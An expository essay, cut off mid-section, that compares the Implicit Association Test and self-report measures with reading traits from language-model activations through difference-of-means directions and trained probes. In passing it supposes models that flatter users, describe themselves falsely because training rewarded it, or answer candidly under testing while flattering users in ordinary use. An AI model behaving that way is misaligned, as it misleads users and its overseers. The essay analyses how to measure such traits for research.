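# Implicit and explicit attitude measures as a precedent for reading traits from a language model's activations

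## The two kinds of measurement and how each produces a score

Psychologists measure a person's attitudes in two ways. In a self-report, also called an explicit or direct measure, they ask a question such as "How warmly do you feel towards this group, from 0 to 10?" and use the answer as the score. In an indirect measure, they infer the score from something other than an answer about the attitude, most often how fast the person presses a key. The best known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles that had used it.

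Researchers have a similar choice with large language models. They can give a model a personality questionnaire and score its answers, or skip the questionnaire and compute a score from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text.

### Why not just ask

People distort their answers to questionnaires, especially on subjects such as race, where one answer is more respectable. They can also be sincerely mistaken. In the 1990s Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that past experience can influence how people behave even when they cannot detect its traces by introspection, as Santos, Do Bú and colleagues (2026) recount in *Implicit association tests for all*. If that is right, a questionnaire cannot capture this influence even when people answer candidly.

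Training can also distort a language model's descriptions of itself. If a developer rewards a model for describing itself as honest, it will do so whatever it does elsewhere. The answers also change with the wording of the question. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, ten rewordings of a standard personality questionnaire. The rewordings kept the meaning of each item. For example, "I have a vivid imagination" became "I can easily picture detailed scenes in my mind". Although the model itself did not change, its neuroticism scores had a standard deviation of 18 points across the rewordings, around an average of 45.

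The IAT literature is mostly about attitudes, while the language-model literature is mostly about traits. An attitude is an evaluation of something, such as flowers, a political party or oneself. Greenwald and colleagues treat it as an association between a concept and a valence (good or bad). A personality trait is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and it has no object. The usual list in personality research is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Honesty is also a trait in this sense, and so is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

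The line between attitudes and traits is blurry in practice. Psychologists have adapted the IAT to measure personality traits, for instance by having people sort words about themselves together with words for the trait. Some of the work on language models concerns states such as boredom, which are neither attitudes nor traits and may come and go within one conversation.

### How the IAT works

The IAT is based on the idea that people find it easier to give two things the same response when they already associate them. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* places it in a family of older reaction-time tasks that includes the Stroop task, where people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in blue. In each task, researchers compare response times under two conditions and use the difference as the measure.

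The person taking the test sits at a screen with a category label in each upper corner. Words or pictures appear one at a time in the middle, and the person sorts each one to the left or the right by pressing a key, as quickly and accurately as possible. Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto (2020), in *DscoreApp*, lay out the seven blocks of a test about flowers and insects:

| Block | Left key | Right key | Function |
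|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers | Insects | Practice |
| 2 | Good | Bad | Practice |
| 3 | Flowers + Good | Insects + Bad | Practice with the first pairing |
| 4 | Flowers + Good | Insects + Bad | Test with the first pairing |
| 5 | Insects | Flowers | Practice with the sides switched |
| 6 | Insects + Good | Flowers + Bad | Practice with the second pairing |
| 7 | Insects + Good | Flowers + Bad | Test with the second pairing |

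In Blocks 1 and 2, the person learns which key goes with which category. Block 3 combines the two sorting tasks, so the left key is now used for both pictures of flowers and pleasant words. Block 4 repeats Block 3 with more trials. Block 5 moves flowers to the right key and insects to the left, and the person has to unlearn the old positions. Blocks 6 and 7 then put insects on the same key as pleasant words.

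Someone who likes flowers and dislikes insects should find Blocks 3 and 4 easy and Blocks 6 and 7 awkward. The measure is "indirect" only in the sense that the experimenter never asks how the person feels about insects. Researchers have long disputed whether the result is also "implicit" in the stronger sense of automatic or unconscious.

In the combined blocks, participants alternate between sorting a picture as flower or insect and sorting a word as good or bad, so they change rules on every trial. A standard test has 60 trials for each pairing, for example 20 in the practice block and 40 in the test block. Researchers usually have half the participants start with the insects-and-good pairing so that the order does not bias the group's average.

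### The D score

To score the test, the researcher first discards any trial slower than ten seconds, and any person who responded in under 300 milliseconds on more than 10% of trials. Greenwald and colleagues observe that such people are pressing keys quickly to reach the end, and make errors on about half the trials. For everyone else, errors add a time penalty. Some versions of the program make the person correct the error and count the full time taken. Otherwise the researcher replaces the response time with the average for that block plus a penalty, which may be a fixed 600 milliseconds. Epifania and colleagues list six variants of the scoring that differ in how they treat errors and very fast responses.

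The score itself, which psychologists call D, is then a simple fraction. For the two test blocks it is

The score, D, is the mean response time in Block 7 minus the mean response time in Block 4, divided by the standard deviation of response times across all trials in both blocks.

Suppose a person averages 700 milliseconds when flowers share a key with good words and 850 milliseconds when insects do, and the standard deviation of all those trials is 300 milliseconds. Dividing the 150-millisecond difference by the standard deviation gives D = 0.50. The researcher repeats the calculation for the practice blocks, 3 and 6, and averages the two results. If the practice blocks also give 0.50, the person's final score is 0.50.

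D divides the 150-millisecond difference by the standard deviation because slower people tend to produce bigger differences. Someone who does everything at half the speed would average 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds. The raw difference would double to 300 milliseconds, but the standard deviation would also double, to 600, so D would still be 0.50.

The division also limits D to between −2 and +2 when the two blocks have equal numbers of trials. If every response took exactly 700 milliseconds in one block and 900 in the other, the pooled standard deviation would be 100 and D would be 200 ÷ 100 = 2. Any variation within a block would increase the denominator and bring D closer to zero for a given difference between the block averages. Project Implicit, a website where the public can take these tests, treats 0.15 as a slight preference, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong. The person in the example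 would be told they have a "moderate" preference for flowers. These labels describe the size of D and don't indicate how the person will behave around insects.

The sign of the score depends only on which block the researcher subtracts from which. In *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth*, Sohn, Bray and colleagues (2026) used a version of the IAT that pairs "me" and "not me" with words for life and death. They scored it so that positive values mean faster responses when "me" is paired with death. Their forty participants were young people who had attempted suicide at least twice. Those who reported suicidal thoughts in the previous 48 hours averaged −0.15, and the others averaged −0.43. Both groups were therefore faster on average when "me" was paired with life, but the difference was smaller in the group with recent suicidal thoughts.

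A D of zero means that the person was equally fast with both pairings. Taking it to mean that the person has no preference requires an extra assumption, which psychologists have disputed. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true neutral point on the race IAT lies about half a standard deviation above zero. By their estimate, the usual scoring overstates by about 30% the proportion of people who show a preference for White over Black.

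Greenwald and colleagues answer with a test that uses three IATs at a time, such as those measuring the associations between self and female, female and good, and self and good. According to their theory, people who link themselves strongly with a group should like the group more, but only to the extent that they like themselves. If the average self–good association in a sample is zero, the other two measures should not correlate. The correlation between two of the measures can therefore be plotted against the average of the third over many studies. If the zeros are correctly placed, the line should pass through the origin. In a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 9,808 respondents, it missed the origin by 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.038). This is good evidence that the zero is not far off in general, but weaker evidence about the race IAT, which Blanton criticized, because the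 line pools studies on very different subjects.

The IAT is not the only indirect measure. In evaluative priming, a person briefly sees a picture just before a word that they must classify as good or bad. A picture that speeds up responses to good words is scored as one the person likes. In the affect misattribution procedure, the person sees a picture and then an unfamiliar symbol, such as a Chinese character, and judges how pleasant the symbol is. The assumption is that feelings about the picture will affect this judgement.

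### How to read a trait from activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers to which every layer so far has added. This vector is the activation at that layer and token. Nobody designed the individual numbers to have a particular meaning, but researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, and an activation readout uses these directions.

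Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used a fairly typical method to track four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight open models. For wellbeing, they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once under a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to be happy and once under a prompt telling it to be sad. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, then subtracted the average for the sad responses from the average for the happy ones. The difference, after some rescaling, is a trait direction. They then chose the layer where the direction best separated 40 other texts, each written to express one pole or the other.

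A made-up example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Say the activations of the happy responses average (4, 5) and those of the sad responses average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Now a new piece of text comes along with the activation (2, 1). Its score is the dot product of the activation and the direction:

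0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

Geometrically, this score is the length of the activation's projection onto the line from sad to happy. The part of the activation at right angles to that line does not affect the score. The activation (10, −5) therefore also scores 2.0, though it is far from (2, 1) and might come from a different kind of text.

We cannot tell from a score of 2.0 alone whether the new text is happy or sad. On the same direction, the happy average scores 6.4 and the sad average scores 1.4, so the new text lies 12% of the way from sad to happy. This is the zero-point problem again, and it is more obvious with activations because a raw dot product has no candidate for a neutral point.

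Ma and colleagues designed their method to address this difficulty. They collect activations under three prompts, one that encourages the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. They then calculate how far the neutral average falls along the line from the discouraged average to the encouraged one. Another language model acts as a judge and rates the discouraged and encouraged responses for the trait, from 0 to 100. If the judge gave the sad responses 10 and the happy ones 90, a neutral average 12% of the way along the line would give a score of 19.6. The result looks like a questionnaire score and is easy to compare between models. Ma and colleagues concede that it also inherits any bias of the judge, and that it assumes neutral behaviour lies near the straight line between two exaggerated behaviours.

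Such a recipe involves many small choices, as scoring an IAT does. To compute a direction for altruism, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair of responses only if a judge rated the altruistic one at 50 or above and the selfish one below 50. This removes cases where the prompt had no effect, which would weaken the contrast. Some researchers average the activations over the whole response, and others use only those at the last token.

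### What a trained probe does differently

A trained probe is fitted to the individual examples, while the difference of means uses only two averages. The most common type of trained probe is logistic regression, which takes activations labeled, for example, happy or sad, and adjusts a weight for each number in the activation until the weighted sum predicts the labels as well as it can. The researcher then scores new text with the same kind of dot product as before. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares a difference of means with two trained probes, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, and the three differ only in how they calculate the weights.

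The two methods can produce quite different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a trained probe can separate the classes better, particularly where the averages are a poor guide to the separation. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that within both the happy and the sad responses, the first number has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 16, and the two vary independently. The second number differs more between happy and sad on average, but it is also much noisier. The textbook solution, the Fisher discriminant, in this simple case divides each component of the mean difference by its variance. That turns (3, 4) into (3, 0.25), or about (1.00, 0.08) at unit length, so the second number now counts for very little. The happy and sad averages are 3.2 standard deviations apart along the new direction, compared with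 1.5 along the old one.

The scores also change. The text at (2, 1) was 12% of the way from sad to happy and is now 30% of the way. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a "filter", the direction from which one can most easily read off the concept, and the difference of means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

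Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often have fewer examples than that, so they cannot estimate the variances and correlations well enough to apply the Fisher formula directly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with this by adding an adjustable constant to the formula. With a small constant the direction behaves like a probe, and with a very large one it becomes the difference of means, so they could also test the directions in between. They worked with truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested each direction for detecting the concept and for steering, which means adding the direction to the activations to change what the model writes. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detection was not the best one for steering.

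A probe's high accuracy in classifying texts shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but not that the probe has found the dimension along which the trait varies. The field's terminology is also confusing. Martorell and Bianchi call their directions probes, although they trained no classifier. Because they divided each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, their directions are closer to the Fisher discriminant than to a plain difference of means.

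### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Psychologists have a well-worn vocabulary for judging a score, and it applies to both instruments.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. The usual way to estimate it is to measure twice. If the researcher compares different parts of a single sitting, the result is internal consistency; if the person comes back and takes the whole test again, it is test–retest reliability. For the IAT, Greenwald and colleagues give averages of 0.80 within a sitting and 0.50 between sittings, so a fair part of what one sitting picks up consistently is gone by the next. With a language model, running the same text through the same model again tells one very little, and researchers vary the prompts instead. When Ma and colleagues did that, their readout of neuroticism in Qwen-2.5-7B had a standard deviation of 0.8 points,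 compared with the 18 points for the questionnaire. (The comparison is not quite like for like, since they reworded the items of the questionnaire but used different questions for the readout.)

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure, and it is the most important of these terms and the hardest to establish. On the IAT, for example, people who do not know one of the categories at all sort its members slowly, which makes the category look disliked. Similarly, according to earlier work that Martorell and Bianchi cite, emotion probes on a model's activations respond to the emotions of any character in a text, so a high score for sadness may mean only that the model is writing about a sad person.

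Researchers can't observe the attribute directly, so they support construct validity with several narrower checks. One is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same attribute. Martorell and Bianchi asked their models to rate their own states from 0 to 9 and compared the ratings with readouts taken just before the question. Averaged over the models, a readout one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. This is very poor convergence, but it doesn't show which of the two measures is at fault.

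A measure has discriminant validity if it does not agree closely with measures of different attributes. An arithmetic test that correlates strongly with reading speed has poor discriminant validity. In the same study, which covered four states, the rating of a state was most closely associated with the readout of that same state in only 9 of 32 cases, even when the researchers took the readouts after the question, where the association was strongest.

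When tests of unrelated attributes correlate, a common reason is method variance, which is variation that comes from the type of test rather than the attribute. Santos and colleagues note that IAT scores depend partly on how well a person switches between tasks. Two IATs on unrelated subjects could therefore correlate because some people are bad at switching.

Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts a later outcome. For the life-and-death version of the IAT, that outcome is suicidal behaviour, and Sohn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an association. Incremental validity is a stricter standard, which measures how much the score improves on predictions made without it. For example, a hospital that already asks patients about suicidal thoughts would want to know how much the reaction times add to the patients' answers.

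Incremental validity deserves more attention than it usually gets in work on probes, where researchers tend to compare accuracy with chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle competing instructions, is an exception. It argues that high probe accuracy is unsurprising, because a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier on only the surface features of each example. Their best probe reached 0.97, 17 points above that classifier. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the probe's 47-point margin over chance.

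The IAT and the activation readout both produce numbers that someone has to interpret, rather than self-reports. A D score of 0.50 is a difference in response times, and a readout of 2.0 is a dot product. Interpreting the first as a liking for flowers or the second as a degree of happiness requires evidence of the kinds just described.

The IAT records a person's behaviour in an artificial task. The person has to cooperate and can fake the result, at least when an experimenter tells them to. The mental associations remain a hypothesis about why some key presses were slower than others. With a language model, the researcher observes the computation itself and can take a reading at any token of any text without setting a special task, provided the developer allows access to the activations. But the score also depends on the prompts the researcher wrote to define the direction. If the model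 uses many exclamation marks when instructed to be happy, the score is partly a score for exclamation marks, even though it is calculated from the model's activations.

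## What the word implicit claims about a measure

When psychologists call the IAT an "implicit measure", they may mean only that nobody asks the person about the attitude. Often they also mean that the test detects something automatic or unconscious. Anyone can confirm the first claim by watching someone take the test, but showing that the attitude is unconscious takes further evidence.

The stronger meaning comes from research on memory. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, started from experiments in which people see a list of words and later complete word fragments. Someone who has seen "garden" on the list is more likely to complete "gar" as "garden" than as "garlic", even if they don't remember seeing it. Greenwald and Banaji proposed that attitudes, self-esteem and stereotypes can work in the same way. They defined an implicit construct of any of these kinds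 as a trace of past experience that shapes a person's responses, such as their judgement of a job applicant, although the person fails to identify the trace by introspection or identifies it wrongly.

Greenwald and Banaji considered indirect measures essential for studying implicit attitudes because questionnaires presume accurate introspection. At the time, psychologists had no indirect test that they thought could compare one person's implicit attitudes with another's, and the IAT came three years later.

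The word "implicit" was ambiguous from the start. A footnote in the 1995 paper lists six overlapping distinctions that "implicit" and "explicit" can cover, including unconscious and conscious, automatic and controlled, and indirect and direct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* traces a second origin of the field to work in the 1970s on automatic processing, which runs without attention and is hard to suppress. Evaluative priming comes from that tradition. Gawronski (2019) points out that researchers who followed it emphasized that reactions are unintended and hard to control, and did not claim that people are unaware of them. For example, a person who flinches at a spider knows they flinched, even though they couldn't help it.

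Gawronski, LeBel and Peters (2007), in *What Do Implicit Measures Tell Us?*, reviewed three common assumptions: that indirect measures reveal unconscious content, that they resist people's wish to look good, and that they reflect old and stable attitudes. They judged the evidence for all three "equivocal".

### Do people know what the IAT will find?

Two arguments that the IAT measures unconscious attitudes are inconclusive. The first is that people can take the test without knowing how they feel about insects, so it must measure feelings they don't know about. Gawronski accepts the premise as a truism, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A bathroom scale also works on people who don't know their weight, but most people who use one know roughly what they weigh. The second argument is that IAT scores correlate only weakly with questionnaire answers, but people who know their attitude and prefer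 to hide it would also produce low correlations.

A better test is to ask people to predict their scores, as Adam Hahn and three colleagues did in 2014. They told participants that they would take five IATs and asked them to predict their result on each, using a seven-point scale, before taking any of them. Three of the tests compared White people with Black, Asian and Latino people respectively, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) reports that the median correlation between a person's predictions and scores was 0.65. Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would fall short of 1, because IAT scores contain a good deal of measurement error. According to Gawronski, accuracy was high whether or not people had taken an IAT before, and whether the researchers described the test as measuring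 "true beliefs" or "cultural associations". Yet the same people's questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with their IAT scores, as is usual.

The 0.65 is a correlation within each person. Suppose Anna scores D = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three tests, Ben scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and both predict 4, 5 and 6 on the seven-point scale. Each person's predictions correlate perfectly with their own scores, but the predictions don't show that Ben scored 0.4 higher than Anna on every test. Goedderz and Hahn use "awareness" for knowing the pattern of one's own reactions and "calibration" for labelling their strength as other people would. Hahn's participants did better on awareness than on calibration, and they tended to describe all their biases as mild. This may be why many visitors to the Project Implicit website are surprised by their results. They may know roughly how they react, but reserve the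 word "moderate" for something stronger than a D of 0.35.

People could also predict their scores without any insight into themselves. Anyone who follows the news could guess that the average person shows a bias against minorities, assume the same of themselves, and often be right. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, therefore tested whether a stranger's predictions work as well, using five IATs on gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of people's accuracy, but their own predictions were more accurate than those of randomly chosen others.

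Goedderz and Hahn studied baked goods because they expected less cultural agreement about them than about social groups. They asked 105 people in Cologne to predict their IAT scores for croissants, cake, crispbread and two other items, each compared with plain bread. Participants predicted their own patterns of scores about as accurately as 359 people had for social groups in the same laboratory's earlier research. They were also better calibrated, perhaps because few people mind admitting a strong preference for one baked good over another.

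*Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, a meta-analysis of 17 replications of Hahn's study, reports an average within-person correlation of 0.56 after a statistical correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 replications, so more from other laboratories would be useful.

The most serious challenge to the idea that people are aware of their implicit attitudes comes from *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*. The researchers created new attitudes in the laboratory so that participants could not rely on cultural knowledge or personal history. On average, participants' predictions of their implicit attitudes followed their explicit attitudes instead. Individual predictions were somewhat associated with implicit attitudes (a standardized coefficient of 0.20), but the coefficient was 0.38 among people whose two attitudes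 agreed and only 0.11 among people whose attitudes diverged. Many participants seem to have guessed their implicit attitude from their explicit one.

A conference poster by Andreychik and Bayha (2025), *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, suggests the opposite. They exposed some of their 204 participants to an unfamiliar stimulus 30 times, too briefly for conscious perception, and only those participants accurately predicted their own evaluation of it. The result is suggestive, but the comparison group had no exposures and so may have had no attitude to predict.

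It is therefore unclear how much of Hahn's result reflects introspection rather than inference. The philosopher Jules Holroyd thinks people have only "observational" awareness of their implicit attitudes, working them out from their own behaviour as an outsider might. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that Hahn's participants made their predictions before there was any behaviour to observe, but they had a lifetime of earlier behaviour to draw on, which weakens the objection. Even if Holroyd is right, the participants could have worked out for themselves most of what the IAT showed.

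People might know what they feel without knowing where the feeling came from or what it does. Not knowing the origin doesn't distinguish indirect measures, because people often can't explain the preferences they report on questionnaires either. Unnoticed effects on behaviour are a more promising distinction. In 2003, Gawronski and colleagues found that people with more biased IAT scores interpreted ambiguous behaviour by a member of another group more negatively, even if they were highly motivated to avoid prejudice. Their questionnaire scores were not related to their interpretations. But the IAT measured reactions to faces, while the questionnaire asked about cultural differences and relations between groups, so this difference in content may explain the different results. Gawronski now calls compelling evidence on this point "surprisingly scarce".

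### Faking, and the age of an attitude

The wish to look good probably distorts questionnaires more than it distorts the IAT. In several studies that Gawronski cites, the two measures agree better among people who care little about controlling their prejudice, which is what we would expect if people who care more were editing their questionnaire answers. But the evidence shows at most that the IAT is distorted less, because *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites research in which people controlled or even faked their IAT responses. Resistance to faking also doesn't imply that an attitude is unconscious. People could know in advance what a test would show and still be unable to fake it, and such a test would be useful.

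There is even less evidence that indirect measures uncover old, stable attitudes. Gawronski concludes that scores on these measures are less stable over time than self-reports. And in the experiments that created new attitudes, those attitudes affected scores on indirect tests, so a score need not reflect an attitude formed in childhood.

### How vague can the construct be?

The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), gives a "pessimistic assessment" of indirect measures on four counts: validity, reliability, prediction of behaviour and causal influence. His more basic objection is that an attitude is a trait rather than a mental state. *Construct validity in psychological tests* (Feest, 2020) summarizes his earlier work making this argument, in which a trait is a broad disposition to behave, feel and think in certain ways.

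One person may act courageously because they feel little fear, and another because of a strong sense of duty. A test of fear responses would measure one basis of courage and would misjudge the second person. Similarly, a fast association between a group and unpleasant words may be one basis of a disposition to treat members of that group badly, alongside beliefs, emotions and self-control. Two people with the same association could then have quite different attitudes. If Machery is right, a better reaction-time test would not solve this problem, because no measure of a single process can capture the whole disposition.

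In *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?*, Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva reply that Machery's findings are anomalies only for people who think indirect measures cleanly measure stable, unconscious representations. If a response on an IAT is just behaviour that depends on the person and the situation, psychologists should expect it to vary. This is a fair defence of the tests, but it gives up the claim that made them famous, which was that they reveal those stable, unconscious representations.

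Psychologists disagree about what "implicit" should mean even when they use the same tests. In Feest's survey, Banaji, Greenwald and Brian Nosek treat implicit attitudes as hidden from introspection. Gawronski and Jan De Houwer think people have access to them but retrieve them automatically. Russell Fazio distinguishes between two ways of retrieving an attitude but rejects the idea that there are two kinds of attitude. This much disagreement makes it hard to see how anyone could validate a test of implicit attitudes.

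In 2009, De Houwer and colleagues proposed a strict standard for implicit measures, under which researchers should show that the test measures attitudes, explain how an attitude causes the result, specify which processes they think are automatic and in what sense, and provide evidence for that claim. By their own account, most indirect measures did not meet this standard. Nosek and Greenwald replied that it would be a mistake to commit to so narrow a theory while the research was still developing, and that the most important test of a measure is its usefulness in research and application. They claimed only that the IAT does not require awareness. A person who scores high might be unaware of the attitude, aware of it but not of its effect on their responses, or aware of both but unable to stop that effect.

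Feest calls a concept that covers several different things "lumpy". Her example is jade, which turned out to be two different minerals that look alike. A test that responds to both is a valid test for jade in the loose sense but a poor test for either mineral. A test that responds to any green stone, or to green glass, is not a test for jade. She argues that construct validity comes in degrees. A test has some validity for a lumpy concept if something the concept covers causes part of the variation in scores. A test can also be valid for a "partial" concept if it captures only one component of an attitude.

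This makes it fairly easy to validate a measure of a vague concept. Validation fails only if the scores vary for reasons outside the concept altogether, for example if differences on the IAT came entirely from people's skill at switching between tasks. But the less specific the concept, the less we can conclude from a score. Someone who has validated the IAT against "unaware, or aware and unable to control it" is not entitled to tell a person that they have an unconscious bias. The measure's usefulness does not justify that more specific claim either. Thermometers were useful long before physicists knew what heat was, but their readings could not show which theory of heat was correct.

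### Word associations in language models

Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted the IAT to language models. Their LLM Word Association Test gives a model a name for each of two groups and a list of words, and asks it to write one of the names beside each word. Putting a man's name beside science words and a woman's name beside arts words counts as a stereotyped association. They tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudiced answers, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, even though such models do well when researchers ask about bias directly.

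The procedure is indirect because the prompt does not ask whether the model holds a stereotype. However, it involves no reaction times, and the model still answers in text. As with any other answer, a developer can train a model to write something other than "Ben" beside "physics". The closest human equivalent would be an untimed word-matching exercise on paper, and many people would see what it was for.

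Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, compared language models with people. Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. The 83 people in the analysis took an IAT and the models took the word association test, both designed to measure whether they link Straattaal words with people from a migration background. The people and the models also did the same explicit rating task. People made the link strongly on both measures. The models also made it on both, and on the word association test the link was stronger in larger and newer models.

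These results show that models have learned the social meaning of Straattaal, but not that they have implicit attitudes like those of the participants. The participants pressed keys under time pressure while the models wrote pairs of words, and similar results from such different tasks may have different causes. Oldenhof and colleagues write that for language models the distinction between implicit and explicit is mainly one of method and may have no psychological counterpart.

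They also describe a study by Bui and colleagues (2025), who used the word association test on German dialects. Models linked dialect speakers with traits such as being uneducated, and did so more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples of it. If the test worked by hiding its purpose, naming the dialect might have produced weaker associations than giving examples, because it makes the purpose more obvious.

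### Is an activation readout implicit?

The word "implicit" fits an activation readout better, because the researcher scores numbers that never appear in the model's answer. But the word could mean that the trait is unreported, unreportable, automatic or uncontrolled. Martorell and Bianchi's readout of wellbeing, which they compared with the models' own ratings, is a good case for testing each of these meanings.

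The readout was unreported only in the sense that the researchers took it before asking for a rating, just as the colour of a person's socks is unreported until someone asks.

It is much harder to tell whether the models could report the state. Their ratings barely tracked the readouts, but this does not show that they had no access to the state. Training may have given them a stock answer to questions about their wellbeing, or the readout may have measured something the question was not about. Inferring a lack of access from low correlations between the IAT and questionnaires has the same problem.

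A version of Hahn's study would be more informative. Researchers could show a model several passages, ask it to predict which will produce its highest wellbeing readout, and then take the readouts. They would also need predictions from a different model, as Rahmani Azad and colleagues used predictions from other people, because any competent reader can guess that a passage about a wedding will score higher than one about a funeral. If the model predicted its own readouts better than the other model did, this would be some evidence that it has access to its own activations. If it did not, it might still do so with a different prompt or some training.

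Psychologists call a process automatic if it runs without intention, awareness, much time or much mental effort. This definition is hard to apply to a single step of a language model, which passes each token through the same stack of layers whether it is completing a nursery rhyme or rating its own wellbeing. If the readout is automatic, so is the rating, and the term doesn't distinguish between them. The contrast is clearer in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher could take the readout before and after the reasoning and see whether it changes.

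The wellbeing readout cannot simply be called uncontrolled, because Martorell and Bianchi found the direction by telling models to be happy or sad, so their method relies on activations that change on instruction. Doing the same with the IAT would mean calibrating it on people who were faking. It is harder to establish whether a model could lower the readout while writing exactly the same text, which would take an experiment that rewards the model for doing so.

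### From "inside the model" to "what the model is really like"

Suppose a model describes itself as candid, but its activations score high on a direction for sycophancy. It is tempting to conclude that the model is really a sycophant. The argument needs five premises:

1. The score comes from inside the model.
2. The direction represents sycophancy.
3. What the direction represents influences the model's answers.
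4. It does so across the range of situations in which a sycophant would flatter.
5. When the score and the model's outward behaviour disagree, the score has more authority.

The researcher calculates the score from the model's activations, but this does not show that the score measures the model's character. Activations also carry information about the language of the text, its topic and much else that helps the model predict the next word.

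Whether the direction represents sycophancy depends on the examples used to define it. If the sycophantic examples all agree with the user and the others all disagree, the direction may represent agreement instead. The readout would then be high when a user says that Paris is the capital of France and the model confirms it. In Feest's terms, the readout might be valid for a lumpy concept of agreement that includes both flattery and agreeing with a user who is correct. Researchers can test this by adding examples where the user is right.

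Even a direction that represents flattery may not influence the answer. A model has to recognize flattery to summarize a novel about a courtier, but it can do so without flattering anyone. To show influence, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a concept is rarely the best one for steering, so accurate detection does not establish influence.

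Machery's view of attitudes is most relevant to the premise about range. If sycophancy is a disposition, it concerns what the model does across many conversations, while a readout covers only particular tokens in one text. The disposition may also have several bases. A model might flatter because training rewarded agreement, because it fails to detect the user's mistake, or because the system prompt includes an instruction to be encouraging. A direction built from one of these cases could miss the others, so a model could score low and still be sycophantic.

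People are least likely to state the premise about authority. Everything a model writes, including its candid answers, comes from its activations, so being "inside" cannot distinguish the real model from the displayed one. The same problem arises for a person who quickly associates a group with unpleasant words but has always treated its members fairly. Some would call the association the person's true attitude. On Machery's account, the years of fair treatment are part of the attitude, and the association is at most one of its bases.

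There could still be a good reason to trust the readout when it disagrees with a questionnaire. Perhaps models with high readout scores answer candidly when researchers test them but flatter users in ordinary conversations. The readout would then deserve trust because it predicted the flattery, and a questionnaire that predicted the flattery equally well would deserve the same trust.

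## When self-reports and indirect measures disagree

Psychologists had to explain such disagreements long before anyone took readouts from language models, because people's IAT scores have never closely matched their questionnaire answers. In 2005, Wilhelm Hofmann and four colleagues combined 126 studies in *A Meta-Analysis on the Correlation Between the Implicit Association Test and Explicit Self-Report Measures* and found an average correlation of 0.24, which means the two measures share about 6% of their variation (0.24 squared).

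Nosek reported a higher figure the same year in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*. He compared IATs with self-reports on 57 pairs of things and found an average correlation of 0.36. The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 52 of the pairs.

Both papers also looked at when questionnaires and the IAT agree more or less. Hofmann and his colleagues found more agreement when the questionnaire asked for a spontaneous reaction, and when it asked about the same thing the IAT measured. For example, how quickly a person pairs a group's faces with pleasant words is more closely related to how warmly they feel towards that group than to their views on welfare policy.

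Nosek identified four influences on how closely self-reports and IAT scores agree. Agreement was lower when people cared more about how their answer would look. It was higher when attitudes were strong, when people thought their own view differed from most other people's, and when liking one thing usually meant disliking the other. Supporters of one political party tend to dislike its rival, but many people who like tea also like coffee, and an IAT can only measure a preference between the two.

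### What measurement error does to a correlation

Two tests of exactly the same thing will correlate imperfectly if either contains random error. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second test)

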